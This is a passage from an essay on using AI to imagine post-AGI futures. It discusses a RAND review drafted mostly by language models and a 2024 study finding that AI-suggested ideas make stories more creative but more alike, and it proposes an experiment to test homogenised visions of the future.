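
The RAND review is an example of using AI to write about the future. Language models drafted most of its text between October and December 2025, while people supplied the outline, checked the facts and revised the drafts many times. The reviewers found invented references, outdated facts and claims stronger than their sources supported. They saw no sign that these errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but remained wary that several models might share the same blind spots.

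That possibility matters more for a scenario than for a literature review, because a reviewer can look up a reference and discover that it doesn't exist. If three models all assume that a post-AGI city has a mayor, a human editor has no reference to check, and one who shares the assumption will probably leave the mayor in. Sarma and colleagues think that working with AI let a small team produce a more thorough review faster, but they had no comparison team working without AI.

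The closest test of whether AI makes imagined worlds more alike is a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some about an adventure on another planet. Some writers had no help, while others could get one idea or up to five from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

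Each writer therefore benefited, but the collection became less varied. If a hundred authors ask the same model what courts will be like after AGI, each may get an idea that is new to them, but many may get the same idea. Foresight exercises like Dator's depend on groups producing different futures, so this loss of variety could be serious.

The stories were only about eight sentences long, and the writers got their ideas from one model in a fixed way. An author who asks for fifty ideas and keeps the strangest might get a different result, as might a group whose members use different models. No experiment found so far has compared depictions of a post-AGI society written with and without AI. Researchers could run one by asking people to describe an ordinary day in such a society and letting half of them use a language model. They could then count how many present-day institutions each description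 keeps and how many descriptions keep the same ones.
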